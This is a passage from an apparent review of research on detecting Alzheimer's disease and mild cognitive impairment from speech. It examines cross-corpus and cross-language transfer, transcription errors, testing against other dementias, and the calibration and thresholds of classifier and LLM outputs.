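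Both methods can also fail in ways that such a test would not reveal. Adversarial training trains the model as if the two corpora had the same mix of speakers. This did little harm in this study because 50% to 56% of the samples in each corpus came from people with AD. If a much smaller share of a clinic's speakers have AD, the method may push some healthy people towards the AD group to make the distributions match. Self-training repeats the model's early errors. A model that at first misses half of the patients will label many of them as healthy and then learn from those labels.

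*Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* (Wang, Rezaii and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to LLMs that accept sound and text. The model answers several times for each new speaker, and the program treats the majority answer as the correct label and rewards the model for agreeing with it. This carries the same risk, particularly since many LLMs favour one class before they are trained on the task.

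### Training on several corpora to prepare for an unseen one

*Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* trained a classifier on three of four corpora (Pitt and three in Mandarin), tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each corpus. The classifier was logistic regression on frozen embeddings from XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. Its AUC was 0.74 on Pitt, 0.97 on the easiest corpus and 0.52 on the hardest, with a mean of 0.77. The corpora also differ in language and diagnosis, so the speaking task alone can't explain the range. But with results this varied, the mean reveals little about how the classifier would perform at any one clinic.

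They then tried GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to whichever training corpus the model currently handles worst. The AUC on the hardest corpus was 0.50, no better than before. Doing well on the hardest of three training corpora doesn't prepare a model for a fourth that differs in some other way.

Their remedy combines the XLM-R score with a simpler score based on four language and speech measures. For each test, the program picks the four measures that best separate the groups in the three training corpora. Giving the simpler score three quarters of the weight raised the AUC on the hardest corpus from 0.52 to 0.615. The 95% interval for this gain runs from −0.004 to 0.195, so it could be due to chance. With equal weights, the mean AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.785.

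The study also found that 59 of 70 speech and language measures conflicted between corpora, meaning that the difference between the groups had the opposite sign in at least one of the four corpora, however small that difference was. A measure with no relation to AD would have the same sign in all four corpora only one time in eight, so about 61 of 70 such measures would conflict by chance. The result therefore suggests that most of the measures carry little consistent information, and is weaker evidence of real reversals.

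A few measures were consistent across corpora. Patients used more pronouns and function words in all four, and the program included the pronoun ratio every time it selected four measures. Pauses were less reliable, since impaired speakers had a higher share of silence in three corpora but a lower share in the fourth. Pronoun use is therefore a better starting point than silence for a classifier that must work in several clinics.

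### Do small models or LLMs lose less?

An LLM might lose less performance under distribution shift, because it has broad knowledge of language and, when prompted, relies little on the training corpus. The closest to a direct comparison is in two papers by Su and colleagues, who built several systems from the same 108 ADReSS training speakers and tested them on 42 people from the Lu corpus.

| System | ADReSS test | Lu |
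|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on perturbed transcripts (SPZ) | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a small model's scores (EK-ICL) | 93.8% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with varied examples and injection (DA4ICL) | 85.8% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with eight random examples | 70.0% | 71.0% |

The plain prompt's accuracy did not fall on the new speakers, but it was already low. On Lu, where always giving the more common label would be right for 64% of people, it was still the least accurate of the four systems. BERT lost eight points but remained more accurate than either prompting method that didn't rely on a small model. The score on the new speakers therefore matters more than the size of the fall. The three better systems differ on Lu by one to three correctly classified people.

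These figures also can't be compared with Madden and colleagues' 70% to show that BERT or an LLM transfers better than word counts, because the studies report different numbers of Lu speakers with AD and probably used different transcripts.

Prompted models can perform very differently on two corpora even when they were trained on neither. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a 2025 model with 7 billion weights, on ADReSS and on LEADS, a study of more than 300 people with an average age of 57. Without any training on the task, it was close to chance on ADReSS and had an AUC of 0.77 on LEADS. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Kimi-Audio did significantly better than always giving the more common label on every dataset derived from Pitt, but not on Lu. Lu has 56 recordings, and with that many, a model as good as Kimi-Audio was on raw Pitt would fail that test about one time in three, so the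 result isn't firm evidence that Kimi-Audio does worse on Lu.

It is even harder to judge how well fine-tuned LLMs transfer. Jiang and colleagues trained BERT, T5 and Llama 1B models but measured transfer only for Llama 1B. Wang and colleagues conclude that written reasoning generally helps a tuned model transfer between ADReSS and LEADS. But when they trained on each corpus separately, classifiers built on BERT and the speech model Whisper did better on both corpora than Qwen tuned with LoRA.

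None of these studies froze a fine-tuned BERT, a LoRA-tuned LLM and a prompted late-2026 model and then tested all three on the same new speakers. The Lu corpus alone, with 43 people, would be too small for that comparison. One system would have to classify at least six more people correctly than another, a gap of 14 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant.

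## Changes of transcription, language and diagnosis

Corpora usually differ in several ways at once, so when a classifier fails an external test, the cause is seldom clear. A few studies have examined one difference at a time, covering three that most clinics would introduce: automatic instead of manual transcription, patients who speak another language, and illnesses that are milder than the AD in the benchmarks or have another cause.

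### Automatic transcription

The typists who transcribed the Pitt recordings included hesitations and false starts. Whisper and similar speech recognisers tend to produce tidier sentences than the speaker said, because much of the text paired with their training recordings, such as subtitles, leaves hesitations out. They can also insert words that nobody said, particularly when a recording contains long silences or noise.

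The usual measure of these mistakes is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where N is the number of words in a careful manual transcript, and S, D and I count the words that the recogniser replaced, left out and added. Suppose a speaker says, "And he's, uh, he's getting something up there," and the recogniser writes, "And he's getting something up there." It has left out two of eight words, so the error rate is 25%. Researchers often delete fillers from both texts before comparing them, which lowers the rate to one word in seven, or 14%. Either way, the missing words were the clearest signs that the speaker was struggling.

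The word error rate can exceed 100% because a speech recogniser can add any number of words. *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment* (2026) reports rates above 100% for Whisper on parts of a German dementia test and attributes them to invented words.

Patients' speech is often harder to transcribe. In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) recorded 208 German speakers at nine memory clinics: 83 controls, 59 people with MCI due to AD and 66 with AD dementia. They compared Whisper large-v3 transcripts with manual ones, after removing fillers.

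| Task | Controls | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | 5.0% | 8.2% | 15.2% |
| Describing a picture | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Describing the picture from memory | 8.4% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| Naming animals | 13.9% | 21.6% | 18.9% |

Everyone read the same story, so the large gap on that task must come from how the patients spoke or from words they misread, not from a different choice of topic. Two other recognisers also made about twice as many errors on the dementia group's picture descriptions as on the controls'. But Madden and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in a small check of Whisper on English recordings.

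A speech recogniser that makes more errors on patients' speech can lower a classifier's accuracy by removing the restarts and fillers that the classifier relies on. It can also raise accuracy, because garbled words are more common in patients' transcripts and can become a sign of AD. But if a clinic installed a better recogniser, the garbled words would disappear, and the classifier might then miss patients whose speech had not changed.

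Some misclassifications come from failed transcription. Taherinezhad and colleagues listened to the recordings that two of their fine-tuned models had misclassified. In one, people talked over each other and Amazon's speech recogniser produced a text unrelated to the recording. Both models labelled that healthy speaker as impaired. In another, the sound was clear but the transcript was missing, and GPT-4o again labelled a healthy speaker as impaired. These recordings account for two of GPT-4o's eight false alarms. A clinic can avoid this kind of error by rejecting any transcript that is empty or implausibly short for the length of the recording and asking the person to try again.

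The word error rate is a poor guide to how much transcription errors affect the results. Braun and colleagues also scored the object-naming and animal-naming tests automatically from Whisper's transcripts. Despite error rates of almost 18% on both, the automatic scores had correlations of 0.92 and 0.99 with scores from manual transcripts. Counting correct animal names doesn't depend on transcribing hesitations or grammar correctly. The same number of errors could reduce a classifier's accuracy more if it uses pronouns, restarts and vague phrases.

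Samanta made the most direct comparison of speech recognisers for AD detection, transcribing the 166 ADReSSo training recordings with two 2022 versions of Whisper, base and small (the larger of the two), and keeping every later step the same. Balanced accuracy rose from 73.5% with base to 78.5% with small for a support vector machine, and from 74.9% to 77.6% for logistic regression. Samanta reports both gains as significant (p = 0.0007 and p = 0.022).

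Those p-values were calculated as if the 25 cross-validation folds were separate experiments, but all the folds reuse the same 166 people. The usual correction, by Nadeau and Bengio, multiplies the test statistic by about 0.37 here, which raises the p-values to roughly 0.16 and 0.37. Better transcription probably helps, but one classifier got about eight more people right and the other about four, which could be due to chance. Samanta also assumed the larger version was more accurate without measuring its errors against manual transcripts, so the study can't show which kinds of transcription error matter.

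Earlier work mostly compared automatic transcripts with manual ones. *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that found markedly lower accuracy with automatic transcripts. The loss may be smaller with good speech recognisers. Fine-tuned BERT scores about as well on ADReSSo's automatic transcripts as on ADReSS's manual ones, although the test speakers differ.

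Cui and colleagues avoid transcription by fine-tuning Kimi-Audio on the recordings. It classified 89% of the test speakers correctly in a combination of ADReSS and ADReSSo, while a text model, Qwen3 8B, classified 80% correctly from transcripts. The recordings may contain useful pauses and intonation that the transcripts lack, but they also contain the room noise that identified Pitt patients in other studies. The combined set has 330 participants, more than the 292 Pitt speakers, so some people are probably in it twice and may be in both the training and test data.

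A clinic that plans to use a recogniser can measure its effect with four runs, training and testing on each combination of manual and automatic transcripts of the same recordings. Training on manual transcripts and testing on automatic ones shows what would happen if the clinic used its recogniser with a published model without retraining the model. Reporting S, D and I separately for patients and controls would show whether errors could act as a cue to the diagnosis. The recogniser's version also belongs in the report, because an unannounced update changes the classifier's input.

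### Translated transcripts

When a classifier trained on English is used on another language, the words and grammar differ, and the signs of AD may differ too. Korean, for example, often leaves out subject pronouns, which gives speakers fewer chances to use a vague "she", so a measure like the ratio of pronouns to nouns may need a different threshold or may not work at all.

Translating the Pitt transcripts isolates the effect of language, because the speakers, diagnoses and picture stay the same. But the translations still contain American patients' mistakes, so they can't show how Filipino or Hindi speakers with AD talk. The translator also has to preserve hesitations and broken grammar, which machine translation tends to remove.

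*Forgotten Words* had 2,000 English transcripts from DementiaBank, half from patients and half from healthy people, translated into Filipino by hand. After fine-tuning on English transcripts, BERT, which was pretrained only on English, had a macro-F1 of 0.95 on English but 0.46 on Filipino. The scores for each class are possible only if the model flagged all 1,000 patients and 878 of the 1,000 healthy speakers. (The paper's text gives a sensitivity of 93% on Filipino, apparently because the English and Filipino columns in one table are swapped.) A plausible reason for the false positives is that BERT breaks unfamiliar Filipino words into fragments, which the classifier treats as signs of disordered speech.

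XLM-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on 100 languages, reached a macro-F1 of 0.94 on Filipino transcripts after training only on English ones, but this isn't evidence that it would work on new people. In each of ten rounds, the model trained on 90% of the English transcripts and then classified all 2,000 Filipino ones, so nine in ten of the test texts were translations of transcripts it had trained on. Multilingual models represent a sentence and its translation similarly, which lets them match a translated transcript to the original. The models trained on both languages, which scored about 0.97, could do the same, because the study describes no step that keeps a transcript and its translation in the same fold.

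The English scores also look inflated. Simple word counts reached a macro-F1 of 0.93, well above their usual 75% to 80% accuracy. Pitt has only 243 Cookie Theft transcripts from controls, so most of the 1,000 healthy transcripts must come from other DementiaBank material, and the model may partly be recognising the source or the task. The training settings were also chosen using the test set. These problems weaken every finding except BERT's failure, which happened even though they should have made the task easier.

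In *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech*, Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on three of four languages and tested it on the fourth. They report that no participant appeared in both the training and test sets. The Arabic transcripts are GPT-4 translations of Pitt, corrected by human annotators, and the Hindi ones are manual translations of part of Pitt. Compared with a model trained on the test language itself, F1 fell from 85% to 76% on English, 82% to 71% on Arabic and 82% to 61% on Hindi.

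Abdelhalim and colleagues describe this as a robust capability to generalise. But if the F1 is for the AD class, always answering "AD" would give an F1 of 72% on English and Arabic and 77% on Hindi, because most of the transcripts come from patients. Only the English score is higher, by four points.

Their best score, 96% on Chinese, is even less informative. The test consisted of 58 recordings from 56 people with dementia, made in Taiwan, and no healthy speakers, so a program that always answers "AD" would get 100%. The score measures only how often the model flagged patients, and the model might also have flagged healthy Chinese speakers.

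### Speech recorded in other languages

Speech from patients in their own language is a harder and more useful test. *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks* (2026) divides the research into studies that pool labelled speakers from several languages and studies that try to transfer a model to a new language. Pooling helps only where a clinic already has diagnosed speakers.

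Jia, Li and colleagues, in *Whisper-Based Multilingual Alzheimer's Disease Detection and Improvements for Low-Resource Language* (2025), retrained the part of Whisper that writes text to output "Normal" or "Alzheimer" for each recording. The training data were English and Chinese picture descriptions and Spanish speech based on passages from *Don Quixote*. They counted mild cognitive impairment as Alzheimer's disease. A majority vote over ten random seeds correctly classified 53 of 71 English speakers (75%), 104 of 119 Chinese test recordings (87%) and 43 of 57 Spanish ones (75%).

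The model classified 26 of 46 Greek recordings (57%) correctly, with no Greek in its training data. The reported scores fit correct answers for 9 patients and 17 controls, so the model missed more than half of the patients. Jia and colleagues then added eight labelled Greek recordings to the training data, cut into 14 pieces and repeated 40 times, and the model classified 28 correctly. In a separate experiment, giving the model each speaker's age, sex and schooling raised the number to 31. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with Greek speech, because patients in the English training data are older than controls. With only 46 recordings, any of these gains could be due to chance.

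The abstract's higher figures, such as an overall accuracy of 81.4%, come from the best of the ten seeds. The paper also lists 237 English training recordings, which is the size of the whole ADReSSo dataset, including its 71 test speakers. This is probably an error in the table, because a model trained on the test recordings should have classified more than 75% of them correctly.

Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Synergizing Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Alzheimer Detection*, also test models on languages absent from the training data. They find that combining sound and text works better than using either alone. This is consistent with the difficulty of the Greek test, where the model relied mainly on sound.

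A clinic can also avoid transfer by training a simple classifier on its own patients or by prompting an LLM without training it. *Multilingual Cognitive Impairment Detection in the Era of Foundation Models* (Hoogland, Koloski and colleagues, 2026) compares these options in English, Slovene and Korean. The English data come from the 156 ADReSS speakers. In Slovenia, 12 people with AD and 15 controls described a modern version of the Cookie Theft picture. The 77 Korean speakers, 40 of them with MCI, answered 16 interview questions.

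To test the trained classifiers, the researchers held out one person at a time and trained on everyone else who spoke the same language. The input was an embedding of the transcript, eleven measures such as speech rate, noun ratio and the repetitiveness of neighbouring sentences, or both. The LLMs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's MedGemma 27B, both from 2025, were given no examples.

| Macro-F1 | English | Slovene | Korean |
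|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Best LLM without examples | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Logistic regression on the eleven measures | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Best trained classifier | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The LLMs did no worse in Slovene and Korean than in English, so the language doesn't seem to have been their main obstacle. The best trained classifiers did much better, but their scores are the highest from 40 combinations of classifier and input compared on the same people. Logistic regression on the eleven measures is a fairer comparison, and it was still clearly ahead of the LLMs in English and Korean. These results are weak evidence about the much stronger LLMs of late 2026.

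The Slovene accuracy of 0.85 (23 correct answers out of 27) almost certainly reflects something other than AD. Several classifiers reached it after training on one patient and one control, while the same embeddings scored below 0.50 on English with five examples per class. Hoogland and colleagues warn that a different interviewer recorded each group and that the files have different formats. Either difference could have affected how people talked or how the researchers divided the recordings into utterances.

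The results that involve a new or non-English test language are easier to compare side by side:

| Test language | Where the transcripts or recordings come from | Labelled data before the test | Result | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filipino (BERT, *Forgotten Words*) | Translated from English | English originals | Macro-F1 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Arabic (Abdelhalim and colleagues) | Translated from Pitt | Three other languages | F1 71% | 72% |
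| Hindi (Abdelhalim and colleagues) | Translated from Pitt | Three other languages | F1 61% | 77% |
| Chinese (Abdelhalim and colleagues) | Recorded in Taiwan, patients only | Three other languages | F1 96% | 100% |
| Greek (Jia and colleagues) | Recorded in Greek | English, Chinese and Spanish | Accuracy 57% | About 50% |
| Korean (Hoogland and colleagues) | Recorded in Korean | Other Korean speakers | Macro-F1 0.81 | 0.34 |

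A sound test of transfer needs patients and controls recorded in the new language by the same people with the same equipment, and a classifier and threshold fixed beforehand. Translated transcripts can still be informative if researchers keep every version of a transcript, and every visit by the same speaker, on one side of the split. Running the frozen classifier on both the translated Pitt test set and the native recordings would then help to separate the effect of the language from the effects of new speakers and recordings. Failure on the translations would suggest that the model handles the language poorly, while failure only on the native recordings would suggest a difference in the speakers, the recording conditions or the signs of AD.

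### Mild cognitive impairment

The benchmarks mostly compare people who have clear dementia with healthy people, but people who come to a clinic with early complaints fall in between. Someone with MCI can often name everything in the kitchen drawing. Because the picture stays in view, the task also hardly tests memory, which AD usually damages first.

Braun and colleagues measured how much a memory task improves classification. They gave Mistral Small 3.1, a 2025 LLM that accepts images, the picture, a list of eight things in it and Whisper's transcript of the speaker's description. The model had to choose between healthy, MCI and dementia without any examples. Its average recall over the three groups was 45.6%, against 33.3% for guessing, and it often mistook MCI for dementia. When the prompt also included the speaker's later description of the same picture from memory, average recall rose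 to 66.0%. When speakers read a story aloud instead, adding their retelling of it raised average recall from 42.7% to 59.3%.

Cui and colleagues found a similar difficulty in Chinese. Kimi-Audio classified 89% of speakers correctly on the two-class English data, but only 55% on a new set from Beijing, and its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.68. In the Beijing set, 166 people described the Cookie Theft picture and the model had to separate three groups. Accuracy was higher, at 64%, when people talked for three minutes about their families, hobbies and health.

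Neither the language nor the third class can fully explain that fall, because the same system reached 86% on an older Chinese dataset that also has three groups. The Beijing set has more MCI and fewer AD cases. Its groups come from scores on two short screening tests, so the model had to predict labels that a single point can change when a score is near a cut-off. Some of the model's errors may be errors in the screening tests.

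Fine-tuned GPT-4o reached a higher F1 for MCI on Delaware (0.82) than for AD on ADReSSo (0.79), although MCI should be harder to detect. Voting over several speaking tasks for each person probably helped, but with only 41 people in the Delaware test set, the two scores are not reliably different. Taherinezhad and colleagues also added a larger model's explanations to the prompt examples for Llama 3.1 8B, which raised its F1 only from 0.74 to 0.75.

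Recent competitions have moved towards the harder problem of detecting MCI. TAUKADIAL, in 2024, provided 507 English and Chinese samples from people with MCI or normal cognition. PROCESS included both dementia and MCI, and one entry, *Linguistic and Audio Embedding-Based Machine Learning for Alzheimer's Dementia* (2025), found that Cookie Theft recordings separated the groups better than the competition's other tasks. In the German and Beijing studies, memory tasks or free talk worked better, so the best task probably depends on which tasks are compared and how the groups were diagnosed.

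A classifier trained on AD and controls needs a separate test on people with MCI before anyone uses it for early detection. The test should use the classifier without retraining or a new threshold, and report the share of people it flags among those with MCI, those with AD and controls. It should also separate MCI due to AD, which biomarkers can confirm, from MCI with other causes. Braun and colleagues' corpus has biomarker data, but the MCI labels in Delaware do not establish the cause.

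### Other dementias

A model trained on AD patients and healthy people can assign only those two labels. Training rewards it for using anything that separates the groups, including short descriptions, vague words and missing details. Vascular dementia, frontotemporal dementia and some other conditions can produce the same signs. Training doesn't teach the model to distinguish these conditions from AD, because nothing in the data shows how they differ.

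Including patients with other dementias can greatly lower a classifier's precision for AD. Suppose a clinic tests 40 people with AD, 30 with other dementias and 30 healthy people, and its classifier flags 80% of everyone with dementia and 20% of the healthy. It flags 32 people with AD, 24 with other dementias and 6 healthy people, so only 52% of those flagged have AD. If the classifier had been evaluated without the patients with other dementias, its measured precision would have been 84%.

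Madden and colleagues tested their best Pitt classifier on a mixed group of this kind, all 54 people in the Lu corpus, after it had missed more than half of the AD patients in the smaller Lu comparison. The paper reports 11 people with diagnoses other than AD, but its breakdown adds up to 12: one with vascular dementia, two with MCI, two with frontotemporal dementia and seven with unspecified dementia. Sensitivity was 0.57, specificity 0.76, precision 0.50, accuracy 0.70 and AUC 0.71.

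The reported results don't fit the paper's description of this as a test of dementia against controls. With 27 impaired people and 27 controls, a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.76 would give a precision of about 0.70. The reported precision of 0.50 fits a comparison of 16 people with AD against the other 38, with 9 of the 16 flagged and 29 of the 38 cleared. On that reading, the classifier was counted as correct on the 11 impaired people with other diagnoses only if it did not flag them.

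The result bears on whether the classifier detects AD or impairment in general. In the earlier comparison, the classifier wrongly flagged 4 of the 27 controls. If it flagged the same 4 again, the other 5 false alarms came from the 11 people with other diagnoses. It would then have flagged 5 of those 11 and 9 of the 16 people with AD, which is not a meaningful difference in groups this small.

That calculation assumes that the classifier didn't change between the tests, which is doubtful. The same 16 people with AD were in both, yet the classifier flagged 7 of them the first time and apparently 9 the second. An unchanged system with the same transcripts and threshold would give the same answers. The AUC also rose, from 0.64 to 0.71, although adding people with similar symptoms to the negative group would normally lower it. The AUC may be for dementia against controls and the other figures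 for AD against everyone else. A count of the people flagged in each diagnostic group would settle the question.

Madden and colleagues consider the specificity of 0.76 encouraging and suggest that such a system might one day help memory clinics decide whom to see first. A specificity that pools healthy controls with people who have other dementias is hard to use for that purpose. Someone with frontotemporal dementia also needs to see a specialist, but this test counts it as correct when the system classifies that person as not having AD. A triage system should be designed and tested to flag every kind of impairment, while a system that claims to detect AD should be tested against other causes of impairment.

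Braun and colleagues required an established AD diagnosis for their patients and excluded people with signs of depression, Parkinson's disease, major cerebrovascular disease or other explanations for cognitive problems. These criteria make the AD labels cleaner, but they also remove many of the people from whom a memory clinic has to distinguish AD.

The decisive test is to run the frozen classifier on patients with biomarker-confirmed AD and patients with other dementias who have similar MMSE scores, without healthy controls. Researchers would then compute the AUC between the two groups. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that the classifier responds to impairment and not to its cause. The MMSE scores need to be similar because a more severely ill group would otherwise get higher classifier scores whatever its disease.

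## Choosing a decision threshold

To use a classifier's scores, a clinic sets a threshold and refers everyone above it for assessment. The usual threshold of 0.5 suits a clinic only if the scores are accurate probabilities and missing a patient is no worse than a false alarm. Neither is likely to be true in dementia care.

### Where the probability comes from

Logistic regression and the output layer of a fine-tuned BERT calculate a probability directly. Training pushes the probability of each correct label towards 1, so a model that has memorised its hundred training transcripts gives extreme probabilities for them, and it tends to do the same for new speakers.

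With an LLM, a program can use the probability the model assigns to its label, but this can mislead when the label is split into several tokens. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which it splits into five tokens. The model was very unsure of the first token but nearly certain of the other four once it had written the first, so the average probability was 0.754. "Healthy" could cause the same problem if it is also split. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by numbering the possible diagnoses and asking the model for a single number.

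Another method is to ask the LLM the same question several times and use the share of "AD" answers as the probability. Five runs allow only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At temperature 0, Taherinezhad and colleagues saw only slight differences between runs, so nearly every share would be 0 or 1. Agreement between runs also shows only that the model is consistent, since a model that favours "AD" can give the same wrong answer five times.

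The LLM can also output a probability, as Mistral did in *MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection*. These probabilities ranked speakers well, but the paper doesn't measure their calibration. They probably reflect the examples in the prompt, where half the speakers were patients, all with probabilities above 0.5. Mistral left out the probability when the examples had none, as it did with comments.

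A model can rank speakers better than another model and still label fewer of them correctly. Without examples, Mistral v0.3 had an AUC of 0.66 and v0.2 had 0.63, but v0.3 labeled only 54% of speakers correctly, against 65% for v0.2. A different threshold on v0.3's written probabilities might have raised its accuracy.

An LLM's stated confidence can be roughly right on average but wrong for the hardest cases. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on written patient cases. In most conditions, the model answered every trial correctly with an average confidence between 75% and 85%, which is too low. The exception was moderate Alzheimer-type illness with conflicting signs of depression, where the model was right in 4 of 9 trials with an average confidence of 72.8%. It was only slightly less confident when wrong (70%) than when right (76%).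 Nine trials are too few to show overconfidence, since the confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 19% to 73%. But depression is a common reason for memory complaints, so a memory clinic would see many such cases.

### Checking whether the probabilities are right

Calibration matters because two models can rank people equally well but refer very different numbers of them. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of heart disease risk with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, one selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment and the other selected 206, because it overestimated everyone's risk.

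The usual check is a reliability curve. The researcher groups people by predicted probability and plots each group's average prediction against the share who have AD. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the predictions for that group were too high. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum for such a curve of 200 people with the condition and 200 without it. Dividing the 48 ADReSS test speakers into ten groups would leave only about five in each.

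For small datasets, a simpler calibration check with two numbers is acceptable. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high overall. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme, as they usually are after overfitting.

Predicted probabilities can rise with severity without being well calibrated. Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, call their classifier well calibrated partly because its probabilities rise as MMSE scores fall. Probabilities that were all too high could show the same pattern.

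The Brier score combines calibration and ranking in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for AD and 0 for a control. Here is an invented example with four people:

| Predicted probability of AD | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | AD (1) | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | Control (0) | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | AD (1) | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | Control (0) | 0.04 |

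The average is 0.225. Lower is better, but predicting 0.5 for everyone would score 0.25, so these predictions are barely useful.

The Brier score a model has to beat depends on how common the disease is. In a group where 10% have AD, predicting 10% for everyone gives a score of 0.09. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures* reports 0.060 for a model that combines a questionnaire with speech to detect cognitive impairment in people tested remotely. The paper's other figures imply that about 8% of the group were impaired, and predicting 8% for everyone would score 0.072, so the model's improvement is much smaller than a comparison with 0.225 would suggest. Its calibration slope of 0.87 and intercept of 0.02, both close to ideal, are better evidence for the model.

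Wu, Zhang and Woodland (2024), in *Confidence Estimation for Automatic Detection of Depression and Alzheimer's Disease*, measured the calibration of a BERT-based network on ADReSS. Their measure, expected calibration error, groups people by the model's confidence in its answer and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The ordinary network had an error of 0.227, so its confidence was off by about 23 percentage points on average. Averaging five networks reduced the error to 0.173, and a network that predicts a distribution of possible probabilities instead of a single one had an error of 0.163.

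Part of each figure is noise. If 48 speakers were spread evenly over five bands of confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured calibration error of about 0.10 by chance.

### Correcting the probabilities

The standard correction, Platt scaling, adjusts the intercept and slope:

log-odds of the new probability = a + b × log-odds of the old probability,

where the log-odds of p are log(p / (1 − p)). The researcher fits a and b on people whom the model did not see in training. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, a prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a prediction of 0.5 stays the same. With a positive b, the order of the speakers doesn't change, so the correction can't improve the AUC. Wu and colleagues used a more flexible curve, which they fitted on a fifth of the training speakers, or about 22 people. It reduced the ordinary network's calibration error only from 0.227 to 0.204.

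If two groups differ only in the proportion of people with AD, the correction needs no new data. A model trained on equal numbers of patients and controls starts from odds of 1 to 1, but in a group where 10% have AD, the odds are 1 to 9. Dividing the model's odds by 9 corrects for this difference, so a predicted probability of 0.7 becomes 0.21, and 0.5 becomes 0.1.

In practice, much else changes besides prevalence. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to expect some miscalibration in any external test, and more of it the further the new group differs from the old one. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of coronary artery disease that was built on patients of whom 31% had the disease, then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The change in prevalence alone would have made the predictions too low. Instead, they were too high (calibration intercept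 −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63), so correcting for prevalence would have made them worse.

The relationship between a speech measure and impairment can even reverse from one corpus to another. In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, impaired speakers talked faster than controls in Pitt and in one Mandarin corpus, but more slowly in the other two corpora. If a score depended mainly on speech rate, a correction fitted on Pitt would raise the probability of AD for controls instead of impaired speakers in those two corpora, and no choice of threshold could fix that.

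A classifier can also rank speakers in a new dataset about as well as before while its balance of errors changes. Lima and colleagues trained a random forest on 100 language measures from ADReSSo and ran it unchanged on all 54 Lu speakers, counting every dementia diagnosis as positive. The AUC was 0.857 on the ADReSSo test set and 0.846 on Lu, but sensitivity rose from 69% to 80% and specificity fell from 83% to 74%.

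This result on Lu is much better than the AUC of 0.64 that Madden and colleagues found for AD against controls. But the two studies used different labels, and Lima and colleagues left the examiner's words in their transcripts. They found that examiners speak more when the participant's MMSE score is lower, so some of what transferred may be the examiners' prompting.

### What a positive result means when AD is rare

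If π is the share of people tested who have AD, then

precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have AD. Madden and colleagues' classifier had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of about 0.91 on their Pitt test set. At those rates, it would find 93 of the patients and falsely flag about 81 of the 900 people without AD. A little over half of the flagged people would have AD, compared with 92% on the Pitt test set, where more than half the transcripts came from patients.

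In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have AD, a classifier with the sensitivity of 0.44 and specificity of 0.86 reported for the Lu corpus finds 44 patients, misses 56 and falsely flags 126 controls. About a quarter of the people it flags have AD. A negative result is also weak evidence, since 93% of the people it clears are healthy, compared with 90% of the whole group.

Madden and colleagues suggest that a screening version would need a lower threshold, to raise sensitivity above 0.85 even if that means more false alarms. When they tuned the threshold to reach 0.85 on Lu, precision fell to 0.39. The classifier must have found 13 or 14 of the 16 patients and flagged 20 to 22 of the 27 controls. Flagging all 43 people would have given a precision of 0.37. They also chose this threshold using the same speakers they tested it on, which makes the result look better than it should.

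| Per 1,000 people, 100 with AD | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flagged people who have AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt test figures | 93 | 7 | 81 | 53% |
| Lu figures, original threshold | 44 | 56 | 126 | 26% |
| Lu figures, retuned threshold | 85 | 15 | About 700 | 11% |

The remote questionnaire-and-speech model was tested on a group where impairment was about as rare as in this example. Its developers fixed the threshold at 0.066 before the test, and it had a sensitivity of 0.874 and a specificity of 0.746. Of the people it flagged, 23% were impaired. Madden and colleagues' classifier would have similar precision with its Lu figures, but would find half the share of impaired people. The remote model also used questionnaire answers, so its results don't show how well speech alone would do.

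### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A clinic can calculate its threshold from a judgement about harm. Suppose that missing a patient is k times as bad as referring a healthy person. For someone with probability p of having AD, referral is the better choice when p × k is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1 / (1 + k).

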